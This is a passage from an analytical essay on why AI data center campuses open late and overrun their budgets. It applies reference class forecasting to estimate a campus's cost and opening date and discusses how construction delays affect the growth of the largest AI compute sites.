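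The Financial Times also blamed inexperience. AI companies in a hurry for computing capacity signed deals with firms that had built little, and investors didn't look closely enough at whether the projects were feasible. Some executives expect the number of small AI cloud companies to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten, according to The Information. If one of these companies fails, a project could stop even after its owner has committed the money.

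Nebius's site in New Jersey, the one with the air permit trouble, is an example of how inexperience delays construction. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Late suppliers added two months, and then the cooling and electrical systems took far longer than the shell. DataOne had promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 by then. SemiAnalysis thinks the first 50 were complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months instead of four.

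A build time of 10 or 11 months is still very fast by the industry's standards. A more experienced developer might have promised to finish in 15 months, done so, and been counted as on time.

Established developers miss dates too. QTS had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024, and Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of it was still under construction despite commitments to open by the end of 2025. Wang says delays are worst among smaller and newer companies, which may well be true. But trackers are more likely to catch delays at a company like QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, than at Amazon or Meta, which don't share their timelines.

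### Why these rates are not overruns

Half of announced capacity is late, a smaller share than the nine in ten megaprojects that Flyvbjerg estimates go over budget. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Flyvbjerg starts from the final investment decision, while most of the trackers start from an announcement, when the developer may have no land, power or tenant.

Suppose a developer proposes the same 500-megawatt campus in five counties, each with a 2026 opening date, then commits money to one of them and opens it on time. Only 0.5 of the 2.5 gigawatts announced is built by the promised date, so the failure rate is 80 percent across all announcements but zero among projects the developer committed money to.

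The rates can also understate delays. Suppose an owner commits money in 2023 to a building due in January 2025, moves the date to January 2026 during construction, and meets the new date. Goldman's measure covers only projects due within the next four quarters, so it could count this building as on time even though it opened a year late. Some of the projects in Sightline's count whose dates were quietly changed may be similar cases.

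The share of late projects also doesn't show how late they were. The 45 percent figure for dams is an average delay, whereas the 29 projects behind the 26 percent figure could have been late by a month or by three years. SynMax's average shift of 192 days is more comparable to the dam figure, but it covers only projects whose dates already looked too early. Nobody can convert it to a percentage of the planned schedule without the date of each investment decision.

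### Faster construction, later openings

SynMax found that the median build got five months shorter in 2025. This is consistent with so many missed dates because an opening date also depends on when the work starts. If the median build now takes 18 months, it probably used to take about 23. A developer who saves those five months but starts ten months late because of a delayed power contract still opens five months late.

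The growth in announcements has a similar effect. As speculative projects make up more of the total, a larger share of projects miss their dates, even if serious builders do as well as before.

SynMax argued in July that this explains nearly all of the delay, and that projects already under construction were on schedule. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* offers some support. Half of the projects that companies originally promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead. Many of those promised for the last quarter of 2027 had not cleared theirs that far ahead.

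That explanation is too simple, because it doesn't fit SynMax's own test. The median build takes 18 months, so most projects due by June 2026 should have broken ground before September 2025, yet half the capacity on the list was late. Some of the late capacity surely hadn't started construction, but that probably wasn't true of all 5.5 gigawatts. "On schedule" may also refer to SynMax's schedule rather than the developer's.

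SynMax also measures when a building looks complete and assumes that it gets power soon after, which Meta's tents at Prometheus did not. A project that breaks ground has usually secured its labor, equipment and financing, so it will probably open eventually, but its tenant should still allow for a delay of several months.

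## Forecasting a campus's cost and date from past projects

A lender has to judge a campus before it is built, and nobody has overrun records for finished gigawatt campuses. The lender can still use reference class forecasting, which means finding similar finished projects and assuming the new one will do about as well as they did, whatever its builders promise.

### The outside view

The idea of forecasting from past projects goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people underestimate costs and completion times because they concentrate on their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. Kahneman called this the inside view, as opposed to the outside view, which starts from the results of similar ventures.

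*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) retells an example from Kahneman's own work. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, and its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one member, an expert on curricula, how comparable teams had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess, which was as hopeful as everyone else's.

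The planners of an AI campus can make the same mistake with a schedule of 10,000 activities. Adding detail to the schedule doesn't help them estimate how often projects meet such schedules.

### From past projects to an uplift

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. Calculate each project's overrun and sort the results from smallest to largest.
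3. Decide what risk of overrun is acceptable, and read off the uplift, which is the percentage to add to the estimate.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the first practical use of the method, in which the reference class for roads had 172 finished projects. Forty percent ran over by 10 percent or less, and 80 percent ran over by 32 percent or less. So the owner of a road estimated at $100 million who accepts a one-in-five risk of overrun should budget $132 million. Forecasters call this a P80 budget because it has an 80 percent chance of being enough. For rail, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds 40 percent to the estimate even for a P50 budget, which has a 50 percent chance of being enough.

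The choice of reference class matters most, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls it "both art and science". Statistics can help only if there are enough projects. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* had 22 storage facilities, too few for a good distribution. It pooled them with 194 nuclear power plants after tests found no significant difference between the two groups' overruns. It left out underground mines because their cost overruns were significantly smaller.

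The same tests found no significant difference between two kinds of storage facility with median overruns of 40 and 73 percent, but with only 11 facilities of each kind, they could easily have missed a real one. Power plants made up nine-tenths of the final class, which gave uplifts of 67 percent at P50 and 202 percent at P80. The Swiss authorities estimated that their waste project would cost 12 billion francs. The study recommended about 14 billion for even odds of staying within budget and 25 billion for 80 percent certainty.

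A forecaster with data on five AI campuses would be in a worse position, because statistical tests on so few projects probably couldn't distinguish the campuses from solar farms or ordinary buildings.

In the last step, an owner may also want to adjust the forecast because it thinks the new project is less risky than others in its class. Flyvbjerg's group allows such adjustments only with strong evidence, because they can bring back the original optimism, such as a developer's belief that its campus is better run than average.

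### A test on Hong Kong roads

Britain's transport department has used the method since 2004, and Denmark requires it for large road and rail projects. Kahneman called it "the single most important piece of advice" for making forecasts more accurate. There is much less evidence that its forecasts are accurate than this support suggests.

In 2012, the Hong Kong government commissioned one of the few published tests. For *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) collected the records of 25 road projects that had each cost over 100 million Hong Kong dollars (about $13 million) and calculated uplifts for three stages of planning.

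| Stage of the estimate | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Time, P50 | Time, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project accepted in principle | +13% | +44% | +26% | +75% |
| Resources set aside | +7% | +34% | +22% | +53% |
| Funding approved, ready for tenders | −1% | +14% | +8% | +26% |

The same roads needed a P80 cost uplift of 44 percent for estimates made at the first stage and 14 percent for those made at the last. An uplift calculated for one stage is therefore wrong for an estimate made at another.

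Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the cost uplifts for the first stage by leaving out one project at a time, calculating the uplifts from the other 17, and checking whether these would have covered the missing project's overrun. The P50 uplift was enough for 9 of the 18 projects and the P80 uplift for 14, or 78 percent. The researchers conclude that the reference class is robust.

But any 18 different numbers would have passed this test with almost the same scores. If one of the nine lowest is left out, the median of the other 17 is the tenth lowest of the original 18, which is higher than the missing number; if one of the nine highest is left out, the median is the ninth lowest, which is lower than the missing number. The P50 score is therefore always 9 of 18. With the interpolation that the study's figures imply, the P80 score is always 13 or 14.

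A real test would calculate uplifts from older projects and apply them to newer ones. Hong Kong's records suggest that the uplifts would have done less well on such a test, because estimates there became more accurate after the government introduced a formal risk analysis in 1993. The researchers excluded projects begun before then, and uplifts based on those projects would probably have been too high.

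Something similar may have happened in Britain. A transport official told the researchers in 2012 that project costs were under control and that the uplift was now "too high against the actual delivery". The study also reports smaller overruns on British projects that used the method, but gives no figures. A larger budget is easier to meet, so smaller overruns don't prove that the projects cost less. Managers may spend the extra money because they have it, though the study found no strong evidence of this in Hong Kong.

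Forecasting from past projects is a sensible way to correct for optimism, but its percentages go out of date. This is a serious problem for AI campuses, because most of the available data on ordinary data centers predate the boom.

### The cost of one campus

Suppose an owner is about to approve a one-gigawatt campus that should take 24 months and cost $10 billion, excluding chips. The budget allots $6 billion to the data halls, $3 billion to a gas plant and $1 billion to transmission. These are round numbers for illustration.

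The simplest forecast multiplies the budget by the mean overrun of a project type in the database of Flyvbjerg and colleagues. The owner can also split the campus and use a different type for each part:

6 × 1.12 + 3 × 1.18 + 1 × 1.08 = 11.34

This forecast uses the mean overrun of wind farms for the data halls, of fossil thermal power projects for the gas plant, and of electricity transmission projects for the power lines.

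| Reference class | Forecast cost |
|---|---|
| Whole campus as a solar farm (1.01) | $10.1 billion |
| Split, with halls as wind farms | $11.3 billion |
| Split, with halls as buildings | $14.1 billion |
| Whole campus as a building (1.58) | $15.8 billion |

The choice of class moves the forecast by $5.7 billion, more than half the original budget.

Treating the campus as a building assumes that crews gain nothing from building the same hall repeatedly. It also applies a building's overrun to a gas plant and a power line, for which better data exist. Treating the campus as a solar farm assumes that crews gain too much from repetition, because a solar developer doesn't have to connect liquid cooling or redesign half the site for a new rack.

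Forecasting the gas plant, transmission and data halls separately is the most sensible of these options, because it uses the gas and transmission data where they fit and limits the disagreement to the halls. But separate forecasts may leave out the cost of joining the parts, whereas the database's figure for a whole building includes the cost of making its systems work together. Problems in one part can also harm another. For example, a late gas plant could leave the owner paying electricians to wait.

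With the split, the estimate varies by about $2.8 billion depending on whether the halls overrun like wind farms or like buildings. Foresight's average overrun of 6 percent for older data centers would put the campus at $11.0 billion, and nPlan's looser figure of 30 percent would put it at $12.4 billion. Both totals are closer to the wind farm estimate than to the building estimate, so $11 to $12.5 billion is a reasonable central range.

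All the forecasts from Flyvbjerg's table are in constant prices. If construction prices rise 6 percent a year and the average dollar is spent a year after approval, the $11.3 billion becomes $12.0 billion in cash, not including interest.

### Why a mean is a weak guide

Those forecasts use means because Flyvbjerg and colleagues publish means for each project type, not full distributions. In the procedure itself, the owner first chooses how much risk to accept, which gives a very different forecast from the mean when the distribution has fat tails.

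Of the 11,011 projects in the database, 5,596 (51 percent) went over budget, so the median project finished at its budget or just above it. The mean overrun across all projects was 52 percent. For a $10 billion project drawn at random from the database, the P50 budget would be a little over $10 billion, while the mean cost would be $15.2 billion.

At least 71 percent of buildings also cost less than the mean of 1.58 times budget would predict, since only 28.5 percent ran over by more than 50 percent. The $15.8 billion forecast is therefore fairly cautious as a budget, but too high as an estimate of the typical outcome.

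A mean is also unstable when the class is small. The solar figure comes from 41 projects. If the next solar farm cost five times its estimate, the median overrun would barely change, but the mean would rise from 1 percent to more than 10 percent. That increase would add about $1 billion to the forecast for the campus.

The shares of projects above 1.5 are more useful to a lender than any of the means, because they show how likely $15 billion is to be enough. Of the project types used here, only buildings passed 1.5 more than a fifth of the time. A lender who accepts a one-in-five risk could therefore settle on $15 billion in every case except the building, without deciding exactly how modular a data hall is.

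### The date

The only average delay from actual data centers is Foresight's 34 percent. Applied to a 24-month schedule, it gives a delay of about 8 months and an opening in month 32.

The 34 percent delay is probably a percentage of the whole planned period, including any time before construction, because Foresight tries to track schedules from a project's announcement. If the owner of this campus announced it a year before breaking ground, the plan was 36 months long, and a 34 percent delay is about 12 months. Applying the percentage only to the 24 months of construction would underestimate the delay by about four months.

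The average also doesn't show how much delays vary, and Foresight hasn't published their distribution. Hong Kong's road projects offer a rough guide. At the first stage of planning, their average delay was 58 percent, but the median was 26 percent because a few very late projects raised the average. If data center delays follow the same distribution, scaled to an average of 34 percent, the median is about 15 percent and the P80 is about 44 percent. The 24-month campus would then have a 50 percent chance of opening by month 28 and an 80 percent chance of opening by month 35. This estimate is crude because it relies on road data, but giving a tenant both dates is better than giving a single one.

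A small dataset from Occam Edge, a company that sells risk tracking, points to a similar range. Its report, *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, scored 18 power projects, some at data centers and others at mines and gas terminals, on how standardized they were. The most standardized third averaged about 2 months of delay and the least standardized third about 10. Each third has only six projects, so the difference is only tentative support for repeating a design. The reported on-time rates of 67 and 33 percent correspond to four and two projects out of six.

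Permits had the strongest link to delay in that sample. Projects that got their permits in under a year were 1.4 months late on average, compared with 15 months for those that waited more than three years. If that pattern holds, an owner can improve on the 34 percent forecast by checking whether the gas plant already has its air permit.

Month 32 would be later than the month in which any of the first three campuses reached a gigawatt, but those three were the quickest of their group, so a forecast based on them would tend to be too optimistic.

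### Waiting for the last part

A campus's total cost is the sum of its parts' costs, so a saving on the data halls can offset an overrun on the gas plant. But the opening date depends on whichever part is ready last, so finishing the halls early doesn't make up for a late gas plant.

In the earlier example, a data hall's power, cooling, network and chips each had an 80 percent chance of being ready on time, which left a 41 percent chance for all four. Counting the hall itself as a fifth independent part with the same odds lowers this to

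0.8⁵ = 0.33

If a late part is always six months late, each part has an expected delay of 1.2 months, but the campus has an expected delay of 4 months.

An owner who wants an 80 percent chance of finishing the whole campus on time needs about a 96 percent chance for each part, so P80 schedules for the separate parts are much too short. Certainty that high requires a much longer schedule. In the Swiss study, going from 80 to 95 percent certainty raised the schedule uplift from 104 to 163 percent.

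Delays can happen this way even when planners are not optimistic. Suppose they expect each of the five parts to take 24 months and are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months. The last part will still arrive in month 27.5 on average. If an honest planner forecasts 24 months for the campus because each part averages 24, the campus will be three and a half months late on average. Some of Foresight's 34 percent may come from this error rather than from the biases that Ansar blames.

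The parts aren't independent, since a storm or a shortage of electricians can delay several at once. Delays are therefore concentrated on fewer campuses, which raises the chance that all five parts of a campus are on time. If the five were always on time or late together, that chance would be 80 percent. For most campuses it is probably between 33 and 80 percent.

A forecaster shouldn't add this effect to the 34 percent, because Foresight measured whole projects and its average already includes the wait for the last part. The arithmetic is useful when one part is known to be slower than it was in the older projects. For grid connections, Ansar and colleagues report an average of more than four years from the request to an operating station for 2018 to 2023.

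Suppose the campus needed such a connection, applied for it a year before breaking ground, and got it four years after applying. Power would arrive in month 36, after the buildings' forecast completion in month 32, so the connection would determine when the campus could start operating.

### What a late campus means for AI progress

AI companies want large campuses because more computing power lets them train larger models and run more experiments. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on each chip's maximum speed, at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to about 760,000 at Prometheus in May 2026.

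Power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. The two rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown by about 40 percent a year, mostly because newer chips are more efficient.

The seven-month figure is uncertain because it is based on only ten record-setting data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most estimates of growth fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

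On this trend, the capacity of the world's largest site more than doubles during an eight-month delay. A campus designed to match the largest site on its planned opening day would have only 45 percent of the largest site's capacity when it opened eight months late. The delay could leave its owner renting out a second-rate site instead of leading the field.

Delays will slow the trend only if they get longer. Epoch AI fitted the trend to the dates when capacity came online, so it already includes the delays of the past two years. Suppose companies plan record campuses for months 0, 7 and 14, each with twice the capacity of the last, and each opens eight months late. They open in months 8, 15 and 22, still seven months apart. If each delay were instead one month longer than the one before, the doubling time would rise from seven months to eight, and annual growth would fall from 3.3 times to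 2.8.

One late campus also matters less to the world than to its owner. In March 2026 the largest site had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. An AI company can spread its work over several sites, though training one model across several campuses is still uncommon and companies have done it on a smaller scale.

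### Longer lead times

Epoch AI has also argued that construction times will slow AI progress even if every campus opens on schedule, because larger projects take longer. It estimates that the time from the decision to start a project until the resulting AI model is in use increases with the size of the investment.

| What the AI company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
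| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The argument is that nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, so investors will prefer to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Each tenfold increase would also add about a year to the lead time, so they would have to wait longer to see what each one earns.

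Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, whose computing hardware was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the hardware would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The five-year difference depends heavily on investors waiting. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, so a one-year delay for each tenfold increase would by itself add less than two years. Epoch AI gets to five by letting the delays accumulate from step to step. It is also unsure how long the delay per tenfold increase would be. It begins the essay with a year, but near the end it treats eight months as its own estimate and says that four is plausible.

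So far investors haven't waited much. Companies have started campuses several times larger than any in operation before learning what the existing ones will earn. Lead times haven't clearly grown either. The essay's forecast for Meta's Hyperion was late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of the campus.

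The argument may still prove right, because it has not yet been tested on larger campuses and new chip factories. It is also about a company's total computing power, while the seven-month trend is about single sites. Epoch AI notes that companies can keep making training runs larger for a year or two by devoting more of their existing chips to them.

A slowdown at the largest sites could come sooner. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. It expected that return to come mainly through Hyperion and a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which is due to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. Colossus 2 has grown since the June forecast.

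The trend doesn't include any future delays at those two campuses. If Cedar Rapids opens on time, the record will have doubled about every 10 months from July 2026. If Cedar Rapids and Hyperion are both eight months late, and no other site overtakes them, the doubling time over those two years will be about 14 months. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the slowdown, because Colossus 2 was above the trend line at the start.
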